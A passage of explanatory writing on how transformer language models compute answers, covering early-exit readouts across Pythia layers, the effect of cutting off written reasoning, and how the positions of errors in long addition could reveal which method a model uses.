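An early exit stops a transformer after some of its layers and turns the activations at that point into an answer. The circuit network became more likely to be right with more time, but a transformer does not necessarily get steadily closer to the rule with each layer. Gupta and colleagues measured the preference for the correct name after each layer of several Pythia models. In the four smaller models, this preference was stronger at an intermediate layer than at the end, because later layers partly suppressed it. In the two largest, it was strongest at the end. These results are averages over many sentences, and the size of the intermediate peak depends on how researchers read the activations. A model trained to exit early could behave differently.

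Limits on written reasoning can also help or harm performance. An earlier cutoff might have helped the quantised model that abandoned correct answers, but it would also have ended other attempts before they reached an answer. When Altabaa and colleagues switched off written steps, five language models were reliable only on the simplest tasks. That accuracy result does not show whether the models were following a procedure they couldn't finish or had switched to another method.

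The positions of the errors could show which method a model was using. Suppose a model adds two 20-digit numbers column by column from the right, and the researchers stop its reasoning without warning after 12 columns and ask for the total. If it was following the school method, the last 12 digits should be right and the first eight mostly guesses. If it relies instead on partial shortcuts like those Nikankin and colleagues found, it might get the approximate size and the final digit right and make its mistakes in the middle. Accuracy on whole totals would be close to zero with either method, so it could not distinguish them.
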